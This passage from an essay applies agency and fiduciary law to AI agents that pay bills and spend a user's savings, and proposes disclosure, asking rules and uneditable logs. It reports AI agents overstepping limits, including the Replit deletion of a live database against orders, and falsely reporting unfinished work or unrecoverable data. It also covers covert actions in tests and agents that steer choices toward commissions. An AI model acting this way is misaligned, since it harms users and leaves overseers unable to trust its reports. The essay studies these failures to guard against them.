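It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those whom a model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, and *Selective Elicitation* cautions that a model's choice of product does not measure how much the customer benefits. The study also covered only a single session and cheap books. The harm is easier to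 see in Ana's case, because the sponsored service costs her $960 a year more than a similar one.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on twelve models, adding a user request of about thirty tokens for a table. The request removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. Ana could include such a request in her standing instructions, but she would have to know that she needed it, and providers might find ways around it.

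### Two ways to offer Ana the subscription

The provider could try to cover the Fernhill offer with a paragraph in its terms of service:

> We may earn compensation from affiliates and selected partners whose products our assistant recommends. Details are available on request. By using the assistant, you accept these arrangements and waive any conflict of interest.

This would not be valid consent under section 8.06. Ana accepted the terms before the offer existed, and the paragraph covers every product any partner might sell. It does not name Fernhill or state the amount. It offers the details "on request", but an agent may not leave the principal to investigate material facts.

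A valid disclosure would appear with the offer itself:

> Fernhill and the company that runs this assistant have the same owner. Fernhill charges $220 a month ($2,640 a year) and would pay us $66 of that each month. It would be able to see your bank transactions. Alder offers a similar monthly call for $140 a month and pays us nothing. You do not need either service for this assistant to keep paying your bills. If you agree, we will subscribe you to Fernhill at this price. You can cancel at any time. We will ask you again before the price or our share goes up.

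The exact amount of a payment is not always a material fact. The UK Supreme Court discussed shipowners who knew their architect received payments from a shipbuilder. Because the sums were ordinary, he didn't have to disclose the precise figures. In an older case, a company director's disclosure was inadequate because he told his colleagues that he would earn a commission but not that it was far above the usual rate. Few customers would guess that the provider takes 30% of the Fernhill fee, so Ana should see the figure.

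Even with good wording, the provider would not have dealt fairly with Ana if it had left out a third service at $60 or repeated the offer every morning until she gave in. Since the models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment disparaged the alternatives, fixed code should also generate the comparison, with the same facts in the same order for both services.

### When to ban the payment instead

Ana could compare $220 with $140 in a few seconds, so disclosure may work reasonably well for one large purchase that she approves herself. Commissions should be illegal when the program buys her groceries or printer ink without asking, because disclosing them before each purchase would bring back prompt fatigue.

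Since 2021, the FCA has banned motor finance commissions that rise with the interest rate the dealer sets. When Wrench bought his second car, in 2017, the dealer could set his rate anywhere between 3.25% and 8.25%, and the lender paid the dealer more for a higher rate. Fernhill's 30% commission has the same fault, because it rewards the provider for choosing a more expensive service. A flat payment of $20 from every coaching company would give the provider no reason to prefer one over another.

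Salvi and colleagues also doubt that labels are enough. They suggest that regulators might require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, allow independent audits of system prompts and model behavior, or limit the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use.

If commissions bring in $5 a month per customer, a provider that charges $20 might respond to a ban by raising its price to $25. Ana would at least see that price, but people who rely on free programs might have to pay or go without. A ban on payments would also not cover the profit that Fernhill's owner makes from the sale itself. A regulator could detect that kind of favoritism by submitting the same request many times, swapping the names of Fernhill and Alder, and checking whether the recommendation follows the name or the price.

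Another option is to give the commission to the customer. In English law, a fiduciary's unauthorized profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives it, and a statute could apply the same rule to providers. Fernhill would cost Ana $154 a month after she received the $66, which is still $14 more than Alder. Fernhill's owner would also still have a reason to want the sale.

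## Acting when the mandate is unclear

Even if Ana knows about every commission, her program can still misinterpret her instructions. Suppose she has switched on its power to make gifts, which a general instruction alone would not grant, and lets it pay for them from her savings. Her instruction reads, "Keep up my usual gifts to the family." She has sent her brother $1,000 every December for five years. This December he emails the program asking for $5,000 because his car has broken down and he needs one to get to work.

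The program's permissions allow the payment, and it would fall within the Uniform Act's default cap on gifts if a human agent made it. Ana can afford it, but the program has no clear sign of whether she wants to make it.

### Reading an instruction at the moment of action

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, which the online casebook *Agency Law* reproduces, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. If the agent knows what she meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. If he doesn't, he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his fiduciary duty to her. In the casebook's example, a driver taking a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

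Riedl and Desai apply the rule to a document that must be sent overnight. The principal allows up to $100 and wants the document delivered by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. An agent who chooses UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable has probably read his instructions reasonably, but if he spends $150, he may have to cover the extra $50 himself.

We would judge the $95 differently if UPS paid the agent a commission. The principal left the choice of carrier open, but the agent must read her instruction in light of his fiduciary duty, so he may not use that choice to make money for himself.

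Ana's "usual" most likely means $1,000. Her brother's email doesn't change that, because an agent takes instructions only from the principal and the people she designates, and Ana hasn't designated him.

A principal's wishes may change after she writes an instruction. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes the agent's duty as interpreting instructions faithfully, as he reasonably understands the principal would wish when he decides how to act. She calls the agent an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who decide what would be best for the person they serve.

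Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's authority can end without a word from the principal if circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that she would no longer assent. If the program has read an email in which Ana told a friend that her brother had stolen from their mother, it should check with her before sending him even the usual $1,000.

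A long history of approvals also gives an agent only limited authority. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, which *Agency Law* reprints, Frank Koricic had signed medical forms for his mother, Manda Baker, since 1998. She read little English, and he explained each document to her before signing. In 2005 he took her to a nursing home and signed the admission papers in its office while she stayed in her room. The papers included an agreement to settle any dispute by arbitration instead of in court. It stated at the top that it was not a condition of admission.

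After she died, Frank sued the home for negligence, and the trial judge held that the agreement bound her estate. The appeal judges reversed that decision because Manda had agreed that her son would do the paperwork needed to admit her, but this agreement was optional and waived her right to a jury trial. A program that ticks every box on a website while booking Ana's boiler repair could make the same mistake, since some may be optional and waive her legal rights.

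### When the agent must ask

An agent who misreads an ambiguous instruction in good faith is usually not liable. But if the agent should realize that the instruction has conflicting interpretations, he is ordinarily not authorized to act on either and must ask the principal for clearer instructions. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) quoted this rule from the previous edition of the Restatement and held that a title company, which handles paperwork and payments in property sales, should have called its principal once it faced such an ambiguity.

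"My usual gifts" seemed clear enough when Ana wrote it. But how to answer the request for $5,000 depends on whether she wants to keep giving the same amount or to keep helping her brother as she always has, which she hadn't considered. Under the Arizona rule, a human agent who saw both readings could not simply choose the more generous one.

The "should realize" standard is the difficult part for software, because a language model can confidently interpret almost any instruction without flagging that another interpretation was possible. Fixed code could catch some of these cases by comparing the proposed payment with past ones. It would easily spot a gift five times larger than any before it, but it would miss a $1,000 gift that Ana no longer wanted to make.

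### When nobody can ask the principal

DeMott's picture of the agent as an extension of the principal works best while the principal can form wishes and state them. Under a durable power of attorney, the principal may have lost that ability. The agent then relies on the first of the Uniform Act's fixed duties, which puts the principal's known expectations ahead of her best interest. The drafters at NCCUSL preferred this "substituted judgment", which means deciding as the principal would have decided, because it better protects her right to run her own life.

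*Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (Whitton 2013) argues that substituted judgment and best interest belong to a single sequence rather than being two separate methods. Linda Whitton, a law professor who served as the Act's Reporter, worked with Lawrence Frolik for a national conference on guardianship. They reviewed cases and statutes, surveyed guardians, and put the possible grounds for a decision in order. A guardian starts with the person's own directions and moves to the next ground only when the current one offers nothing to rely on. Whitton suggests that lawyers could write the same sequence into a power of attorney.

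The right answer for Ana's brother depends on how much she has left behind.

| What the agent can rely on | Example | What to do about the $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Her specific directions or stated wishes | She once wrote, "If he ever needs a car for work, I'll pay up to $5,000" | Pay |
| Her general statements, past actions and values | She has always helped relatives through a crisis, usually with loans | Perhaps lend him the money |
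| What would benefit or burden her, including effects on others that a reasonable person would consider | Nothing shows her views, but she has $180,000 and he may lose his job | Unclear, and the answer may differ from one agent to another |
| Her own benefit alone | Nothing is known about her or her family | Refuse, because she gets nothing in return |

Courts have long considered the effects on relatives. Whitton cites *In re Whitbread* (1816), in which an English court increased the allowance that an incapacitated man's estate paid to his niece. He had left no instructions, but the court thought that someone in his position would rather pay more than have the embarrassment of a poor niece. Ana's brother could make a similar argument. But so could any relative who wants money, and Whitton and Frolik warn that considering other people's interests must not turn into exploitation.

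The Uniform Act counts only expectations the agent "actually" knows, while Whitton and Frolik's proposal for guardians adds those the guardian could find out. The difference would matter little for a nephew with a drawer of old letters, but a great deal for a program with access to 20,000 emails. If Ana described her plans for the house in an email the program never opened, a provider could say that the program did not actually know them. The broader wording suits software better, because a search takes seconds. The program should still search only for what bears on the decision, and only in places Ana has opened to it.

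### Best interests in England

Under England's Mental Capacity Act, an agent must act in a person's best interests once she lacks the capacity to make a decision. Section 4 makes this standard less paternalistic than it sounds. The agent must consider whether and when she may regain capacity, and encourage her to take part in the decision as far as she can. He must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Where practicable, he must consult her carers and others with an interest in her welfare.

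None of these factors settles the decision. English law and the Uniform Act differ most when the principal's wishes are clear but expensive to follow. Suppose Ana had often said she would rescue her brother even if it left her with nothing, and her savings had since fallen to $6,000. An English agent would have to give her words real weight but could still decide to keep the money for her care. An agent under the Uniform Act would start from what she expected, and could refuse to help the brother only by arguing that her expectation was not reasonable.

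English law also restricts gifts before any question of best interests arises. Under section 12, an agent with a lasting power of attorney may give presents to relatives and friends on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, if the amount is reasonable for the size of the estate. The $1,000 at Christmas probably qualifies, but a payment for a broken car does not, so the agent would need the Court of Protection's permission to make it.

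### The case for will and preferences

Many disability-rights advocates would abandon the best-interests standard. They rely on Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires safeguards to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace best-interests decisions for adults. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

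The argument is about equality. While Ana is healthy, she can give her brother $5,000, even if doing so is unwise. If she later develops dementia and still wants to help him, an agent who refuses because the money would be safer in the bank denies her a freedom that everyone else has. Treating her wishes as one factor among several does not fully answer this objection, because someone else still decides how much they count.

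A person's will and preferences can conflict. Ana may have insisted for years on keeping her savings for the house and then, while confused, agree to give everything to someone who telephoned that morning. An agent who followed her latest preference could be helping a thief, but relying on her earlier will would mean overruling what she now says. The advocates' better answer is to support her first, for example by explaining the choice simply and at a time of day when she is alert. An AI agent could do some of this well, since it can repeat an explanation without losing patience. If Ana is healthy, support may only require showing her that $5,000 is about eight months of what she usually has left after paying her bills.

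### When expectations conflict with loyalty

An agent who follows the principal's expectations can appear disloyal. Whitton gives the example of Douglas, who wants his wife to be free to use his money for herself and their three children. He has previously helped with a down payment, law school tuition and the legal bills from a drunk-driving case. If his wife continues this support as his agent, she can show that he expected it but not that it was in his best interest. Unless his power of attorney addresses this conflict, the default duties of loyalty still bind her, and a relative could sue her over the payments.

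Whitton proposes that the lawyer ask whether the principal wants anything that departs from her objective best interest. If she does, the document can state that expectation, which implicitly overrides the conflicting duty of loyalty. Or it can relax the duty without stating the expectation, which leaves the agent free to adapt. A written expectation can become outdated, as Ana's "usual gifts" might if her brother won the lottery.

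The conflict of interest would be acute if Ana's brother were her agent and wanted to pay himself the $5,000. With software, the provider could present its own interests as the user's expectations. For example, if Ana has renewed every subscription for three years, the provider may say she expects renewals, including one that earns the provider a commission.

Ana also doesn't have to choose between clear instructions and flexible ones, because she can revise hers at any time. She could keep a dated list of expectations, such as "$1,000 to my brother each December, ask me about anything more", and the program could show it to her every few months.

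### How well people and models predict choices

Substituted judgment assumes that someone close to the principal can tell what she would choose. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and relatives or other surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

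On yes-or-no questions, 68% is a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. The figure may not apply to decisions about money, since a brother can look at five years of bank transfers, while few people have a record of choosing between medical treatments. But it is a good reason to doubt any person or AI that claims simply to know what the principal would have wanted.

Language models have produced mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey. The model's predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. This comparison is fairer than raw accuracy because people don't always answer the same way twice.

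A 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues had less encouraging results. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of models built from detailed information about them averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The detailed information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did not substantially improve predictions of a given person's exact answer. Ana needs an exact answer, because the program could not infer whether she wants to give her brother $5,000 this December from the fact that she is more generous than most people.

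Both projects mostly tested predictions of participants' answers in surveys and experiments, where a wrong prediction does not harm the participant. Their results are therefore little evidence of how often a program would be right when spending someone's savings.

### Whether AI agents keep to a clear mandate

Even perfect predictions would not help if an AI agent ignored its limits. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents respect their limits with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A simulated principal gave each agent two figures. The agent could accept any offer better than the first without asking, had to ask the principal about offers between the two, and could not accept any offer worse than the second. Asking used up one of its ten turns.

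Suppose the program is selling Ana's old bicycle. It may accept $300 or more without asking her, and it must never accept less than $250. It should refuse $240 and accept $310. If a buyer offers $270, it has to ask her.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models as agents in negotiations. To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome, stay within the principal's limits, get any required approval before acting and keep her secrets. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of the negotiations. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test worked.

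Across all the models, 48% of deals involved at least one breach. The models accepted an offer without asking, or shared a protected document without approval, in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Revealing the principal's limit was more common. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the company had offered a $140 credit. The AI agent asked for $165 but said $145 would be enough, and got $145.

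In some negotiations, the principal tightened her limit partway through and gave the agent a clear new number. Under DeMott's account, the agent then had to follow her latest wishes. Of the deals that models reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu tried several remedies on one model. A checklist of fiduciary duties in its instructions made no significant difference. A separate set of instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59% to 26%, so the overall success rate fell. A hard-coded check on binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorized deals but could not stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages.

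These results probably understate what the best current products can do, because Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran reasoning models with their reasoning switched off or set low. But the simulated principal gave exact figures and always answered, so the models never had to work out what "usual" meant. The test therefore shows how well models keep to a clear mandate, which should be easier than acting on an unclear one.

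### Infer, ask or refuse

Answering a question takes Ana a little time, so the program should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the value of that time. Suppose she values the minute it takes to answer at $1. If the program has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong grocery delivery slot, and a mistake would cost $5 to fix, the expected loss is 50 cents, so it should choose without asking her.

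Her brother wants $4,000 more than usual. With the same 10% chance of error, the expected loss is $400, so the program should ask. It would have to be wrong less than once in 4,000 times to justify paying without asking. Nothing in the research on surrogates or language models suggests such accuracy, and a program's estimate of its confidence may be wrong too.

Waiting can also be expensive. Suppose a pipe bursts while Ana is on a ten-hour flight. A plumber charges $400, and the delay could cause $10,000 of damage. The program should call the plumber if it has the money to pay him, because almost any owner would want this and stopping a leak is a necessary part of looking after a house. The car is less urgent. The program could send the usual $1,000, tell Ana's brother that she will decide about the rest, and wait until she lands.

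When an instruction from Ana is unclear, the program should usually ask her about it, but it should refuse if the payment would be illegal or she has already ruled it out. It should not treat silence as consent, since an unanswered message may only mean that her phone is off. If a request in her brother's name arrives from an address he has never used, the program should tell her that it may be a scam and pay nothing to the new account until she has spoken to her brother.

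The question itself should be neutral and short, given how persuasive AI systems can be. For example:

> Your brother has asked for $5,000 to replace his car. You usually give him $1,000 in December. Should I send $1,000, $5,000, another amount, or nothing?

Ana might choose something no one would have predicted, such as lending him her own car for a month, which is a good reason to ask her even when the program is fairly sure of the answer. She may also not have an answer yet, because people often work out what they want only when asked.

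### Habits, and preferences the program helped to create

A program that learns from Ana's approvals may come to predict what she will accept, which is not always what she wants. She may have sent $1,000 every year because she never thought about the amount. If the program keeps sending $1,000, the program's record will look better each year, although it shows only that she didn't object.

The problem is worse if the program influences the habit. Suppose it suggests increasing the gift by half each December, and Ana, who is busy, taps "OK". After four increases, the gift would be more than $5,000. The program could then describe $5,000 as her usual amount and cite her approvals as evidence, although it had suggested every increase. Training on customers' ratings could encourage this, as well as the dependence that Sharma and colleagues studied.

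One reply is that other people shape our wishes too. Douglas trusts his wife to decide for him partly because they have made decisions together for years, and nobody would ignore his views just because she influenced them. Ana might also be glad that the program made her more generous. If every influence made a preference suspect, an agent could hardly follow anyone's wishes.

This reply is right about influence in general, but Douglas can see who is persuading him, and his wife will live with the results of their decisions. Ana's provider, by contrast, may profit from a preference that its program created. The objection is also much stronger against some uses of habit than others. Five years of $1,000 gifts are good evidence that Ana would make another, but weak evidence that she would give five times as much. Similarly, years of signing medical forms did not allow Frank Koricic to give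 up his mother's right to go to court.

A program should therefore record who first suggested each choice, and should not treat Ana's acceptance of its own suggestions as evidence that it may go further. It should give more weight to an instruction she wrote unprompted than to twenty taps on "OK".

Providers could also measure how much their programs influence the choices they are meant to predict. For a random tenth of the decisions that need her approval, Ana would give her answer before seeing the program's suggestion. If the program predicted 95% of her answers when she saw its suggestion first but only 70% when she didn't, much of its apparent accuracy would come from her following its suggestions. The provider should use the lower figure when deciding what the program may do without her approval.

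If Ana agrees to pay for the car, the program should record a single gift of $5,000 for it and leave her usual gift next December at $1,000.

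## Informing the principal and giving an account

If the program sends Ana's brother $5,000 and records the gift correctly, the record is no use to her until she sees it. American law gives a human agent three relevant duties. He must tell the principal important facts without waiting for her to ask, keep her property separate and record what he does with it, and show her those records. An agent can perform one of these duties and neglect the others. For example, a nephew might keep accurate books but never show them to his aunt, or call her every Sunday with the news but keep no books.

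### Facts the agent must volunteer

O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, quotes section 8.11 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to use reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty applies if the agent has reason to know that the principal would want the facts, or if they are material to the agent's duties to the principal.

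If Ana's brother paid her bills, he would have to tell her that her car insurer had raised its price by 40%, because almost anyone would want to know that. He would not have to mention that he paid the water company before the phone company. The American Law Institute's test for consent to a conflict of interest covers facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and section 8.11 can go further. For example, Ana might want to know that her brother paid a bill late, which cost her $35, even though she has no decision left to make.

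Ana can adjust the duty by telling her brother what she wants to know. She could widen it by asking to hear about any new payment over $50, or narrow it by saying "Don't bother me with paperwork," though he could not reasonably take those words to cover the disappearance of $5,000. He may also stay silent if speaking would break a superior duty to someone else, such as a promise of confidentiality to another client.

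The duty to inform is separate from the duty of loyalty, so Ana would not have to prove that her brother was disloyal. O'Hare shows why this matters with a dispute at Yahoo. A shareholder alleged that the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had asked a board committee to approve a large pay package for a job candidate while withholding his name, position and qualifications. Yahoo parted with him after fourteen months, with severance worth nearly $60 million. In 2016 a Delaware judge cited section 8.11, reasoned that officers must give directors the information they need, and found that the shareholder had a proper purpose for inspecting the company's records.

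O'Hare doubts that other Delaware judges will follow, because the state's supreme court had earlier based officers' duties on corporate law, where silence is a breach only if it is disloyal. O'Hare proposes that companies write the duty into their bylaws. Ana's provider could similarly promise in its terms of service to tell her promptly about new payees, price rises and failed tasks. That promise would be binding whether or not a court considered the provider her agent.

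### How silence can cost the principal twice

Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, the law generally treats a principal as knowing any fact that her agent knows and that is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never told her. Lawyers call this imputation. It applies when someone outside the relationship makes a claim that depends on what the principal knew.

DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who uses an agent, Bernard, to buy property on which to build a museum. To put figures on it, suppose the price is $400,000. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a woman named Maisie has an unrecorded $30,000 claim on the property. He says nothing because he earns his fee only if the sale goes through.

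If Isabella had known about the claim, she could have asked for $30,000 off or walked away. Instead she pays the full price. The law also imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, so Maisie can enforce the claim against the property. If only Isabella's own knowledge counted, she might own the property free of the claim. She can sue Bernard for the loss, but she can recover it only if he has the money to pay.

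DeMott has a good reason for this seemingly harsh rule. Some principals would rather not hear bad news, and their agents know it. Without imputation, Isabella could hint to her agent that she preferred not to know about such claims and then plead ignorance, and Maisie would have little chance of proving that the two had an understanding. The rule also covers facts an agent has reason to know. A seller's agent who sees sawdust around a building's foundations and suspects termites cannot protect the seller by not looking further.

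The rule has an exception for an agent who acts for himself and against the principal. *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*, an old treatise chapter on the website Chest of Books, quotes an 1899 decision in which a federal court called the exception as well established as the rule. Legislatures can also change the rule. Under Washington State's *Imputed knowledge and notice*, part of its law on real estate brokers, a client is not treated as knowing facts that only the broker knows, unless they agree otherwise in writing.

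Imputation does not apply directly to Ana's program, since a computer program cannot be an agent in law, as Kleinberger (2011) notes, but she could still be harmed in much the same way. Suppose her broadband company emails her that her $60 contract will renew for two years at $75 a month unless she objects by the 20th. The program reads the email, files it and doesn't tell her. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an email generally counts as received once it reaches the inbox its owner uses for such messages, even if no person is aware of it. Ana has missed the chance to leave, which may cost her $360, and the company can prove that it gave her notice.

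### Separate property and complete records

Section 8.12 of the Restatement forbids an agent to mix the principal's property with anyone else's, or to deal with it so that it appears to be the agent's own. It also requires the agent to keep accounts of what he receives and pays out for the principal, and to present them to her. The principal and agent can agree to change these duties.

In *Yates et al. v. Arden et al*, a federal court in the District of Columbia held in 1838 that if an agent mixes his goods with his employer's and cannot tell them apart, the whole belongs to the employer. If Ana's brother put $5,000 of her money in an account with $2,000 of his own and could not show which was which, that rule would give her all $7,000. Arkansas courts similarly placed the burden on an employee who had run a store for its owner and completely failed to keep accurate books. This is sensible,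 because otherwise an agent could benefit from throwing away the receipts.

In *Matter of Djeljaj*, a New York court explained that the duty to give an account falls on an agent who receives money or other things for the principal, whether or not he holds a formal power of attorney. Ana's provider might argue that it has no such duty because it never receives her money, which its program sends straight from her bank to her creditors. That argument would be weaker under the Restatement, which also covers money the agent pays out.

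### Accounts that somebody has to request

Under section 114(b)(4) of the Uniform Act, an agent must keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions unless the power of attorney excuses him. Under section 114(h), he has to show it only if a court orders him to or someone entitled to see it asks. While the principal is alive, the principal, a guardian, a conservator or another fiduciary acting for her may ask, as may a government agency with authority to protect her welfare. After her death, her personal representative or successor may ask. The agent has 30 days to comply with a request or explain in writing why he needs longer, in which case he gets 30 more.

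NCCUSL kept the list short for the sake of privacy. A principal who can manage her own affairs should decide who sees the details of her spending, and a curious daughter or a resentful brother is not entitled to them. (The Act lets a wider group of people ask a court to review what the agent has done.)

The weakness is that somebody has to think to ask for an account. A principal who trusts her agent has no reason to ask, and one with dementia may not be able to. In a New Mexico case published on NMOneSource, a woman managed her mother's affairs for about five years under a power of attorney signed in October 2000. The mother died in 2005, and about three years later the personal representative of her estate sued and sought a full account. By then, some of the disputed transactions could have been nearly eight years old.

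The document can also remove the duty to keep records. CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a casebook chapter, reprints a case in which relatives of Berdena Raak wanted to trace $70,000 in missing assets. In 1986 the court ordered Robert Raak to account for everything he had controlled under her durable power of attorney. It postponed a decision on property he held in trust for her, because the trust document excused the trustees from keeping accounts while she was alive and not disabled.

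The Uniform Act requires an agent to notify the principal unasked in one situation, when he actually knows that another agent is breaching a fiduciary duty or is about to (section 111(d)). If he fails to notify the principal, he is liable for the foreseeable losses that a warning would have prevented. He has no duty to look for breaches. The Act also leaves common law in place where no specific section displaces it, so an agent probably still has to tell the principal, without being asked, that the principal's roof is leaking. He could argue, however, that section 114(h) excuses him from volunteering a list of payments.

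Some state laws are more demanding. Minnesota Statutes' *523.21 Duties of an Attorney-in-Fact* requires an account on request, when the document calls for one, or when the agent has reimbursed himself from the principal's money. The last trigger is clever because it applies when the agent's interests and the principal's are most likely to diverge, even if nobody suspects the agent. The Texas Estates Code's *Section 751.104. Accounting* (2019) requires the agent to list receipts and payments, with their source and nature, as well as each action he took and each decision he made.

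### One month of Ana's money

Suppose that in June the program subscribes Ana to Fernhill, the $220 coaching service, without asking her. At the end of the month it sends her this summary:

> All your bills were paid on time. You stayed within your $3,700 limit, and your balance went up by $380.

Every word is true. Ana began June with $12,000 in her current account, earned $4,000 and moved nothing to savings. Her usual bills came to $3,400 and the subscription to $220, so the program spent $3,620, $80 under the cap, and she finished with $12,380. She might have noticed that she would normally have $12,600, but few people look into a balance that has gone up.

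An itemized account covers the same month in a few more lines.

| Entry | Amount | Balance | Basis for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $12,000 | |
| Salary | +$4,000 | $16,000 | |
| Rent | −$2,100 | $13,900 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Car loan | −$400 | $13,500 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Credit card | −$300 | $13,200 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Insurance | −$250 | $12,950 | Regular bill, usual amount |
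| Electricity and gas | −$180 | $12,770 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Phone and broadband | −$110 | $12,660 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Water | −$60 | $12,600 | Regular bill, usual amount |
| Fernhill coaching | −$220 | $12,380 | New payee. No approval from Ana. The provider receives $66 |

Ana can find the problem in seconds. The spending cap could not reveal it, because a cap reacts only to the total.

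If a human agent had bought the subscription and Ana asked for an account on July 1, he could use both 30-day periods and reply on August 30. By then Fernhill would have charged her three times, for a total of $660. Thirty days is reasonable for a person who has to sort through paper receipts, but software can produce the table immediately. A provider should therefore send it every month without a request, and give Ana a current copy whenever she wants one.

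### When the program's report is wrong

The June summary left something out. An AI agent can also report things that did not happen.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried and recovered it. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented people to fill a database and given him false test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

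The false report about recovery could have harmed Lemkin as much as the deletion did. If he had believed it, he would have manually rebuilt records that he could have restored with a few clicks.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using and attacking AI agents that had email accounts and file storage and could run commands. In several cases the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they hadn't. The researchers collected examples, so their work shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 figure is for unauthorized actions, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports either.

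An earlier experiment, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, measured how often models took what they called covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of test runs, and special training reduced this to 0.4%. But the tests were designed to provoke the behavior, so 13% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The models also sometimes recognized that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. Both figures are for o3, which newer models have since replaced.

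A language model may write "paid" without any intention to deceive if it tried to pay and overlooked an error message. Either way, Ana's water bill is unpaid, and she can't discover that from the model's own summary.

### Records the program cannot rewrite

The remedy is to base Ana's account on sources other than the program's description of its own work. Trust law has a precedent for this. Arizona Revised Statutes' *14-10810. Record keeping and identification of trust property* requires a trustee to ensure, as far as feasible, that the trust's interest in its property appears in records kept by someone other than the trustee or a beneficiary. If a dishonest trustee alters his own books, he then has to explain why they differ from the bank's.

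For an AI agent, the equivalent is an action log that the language model cannot edit. Whenever the program makes a payment, sends an email or changes a setting, the request passes through ordinary software, which can record the time, recipient, amount, result and any approval from Ana. The provider runs that software, so the log protects her against the program's mistakes but not against a dishonest provider. Keeping a copy with another company would help, as would the common technique of including in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to recalculate every later code, and the new codes would not match the outside copy.

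The log should also cover decisions, as the Texas statute does. That includes decisions to do nothing, such as filing the broadband email without acting on it. The log can record which instruction the program cited, but the model's explanation is not proof of why it acted. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers planted hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

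Someone then has to compare the log with the bank's records, which accountants call reconciliation. If the program's log for June listed seven payments totaling $3,400 and the bank's statement showed $3,620, the $220 difference would reveal a payment missing from the log. If the program reported paying the $60 water bill and the bank had no record of the payment, Ana would learn that the bill was unpaid before the water company wrote to her. Fixed code can make this comparison every night.

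Reconciliation would miss the Fernhill payment if the log included it, because the log would then match the bank's statement. So the program also needs to report exceptions, which are events that fixed code picks out and sends to Ana at once. They would include a first payment to any company, a bill more than a fifth above its usual amount, a failed task, and a deadline in her email that nobody has acted on. A rule borrowed from Minnesota should also make it report any payment that earns money for the provider or its affiliates. The Fernhill payment would have met two of these conditions, so Ana would have received a report on the day of the purchase.

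The last safeguard is a reader independent of the provider. Ana might choose her sister, an accountant or a program from an unconnected company. A second program costs little and doesn't get bored, but it should read the payment data and the bank's records instead of the first program's prose, which could mislead it too. It should have no power to move money. The Uniform Act's rule for an agent who discovers another agent's breach is a reasonable starting point for its job, but Ana would also want its supplier to promise to look for problems, not only report them. NCCUSL's concern for privacy also applies here, so Ana should choose the reader and be able to show her sister the monthly account without giving her access to Ana's emails.

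### Logs that are too long to read

One objection is that nobody will read all this. In the New Mexico case, the agent eventually produced an account of about 200 pages covering roughly five years. Ana's program might have opened 600 emails and 2,000 web pages to make eight payments in June, and a log of every step would be far longer than anything she would read after work. A provider could even exploit the length by burying the subscription on page 140 and claiming that it had told her everything.

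The objection is right about the full log, but Ana doesn't need to read it. Minnesota accepts a written statement that gives reasonable notice of all transactions, and hers lists eight payments. The account should include every transaction and leave out the steps in between. The log is still worth keeping, even if it is rarely read, because if something goes wrong, Ana, her accountant or a court may need it to find out whether the program misread a page, followed a stranger's hidden instruction or did what the provider had told it to do.

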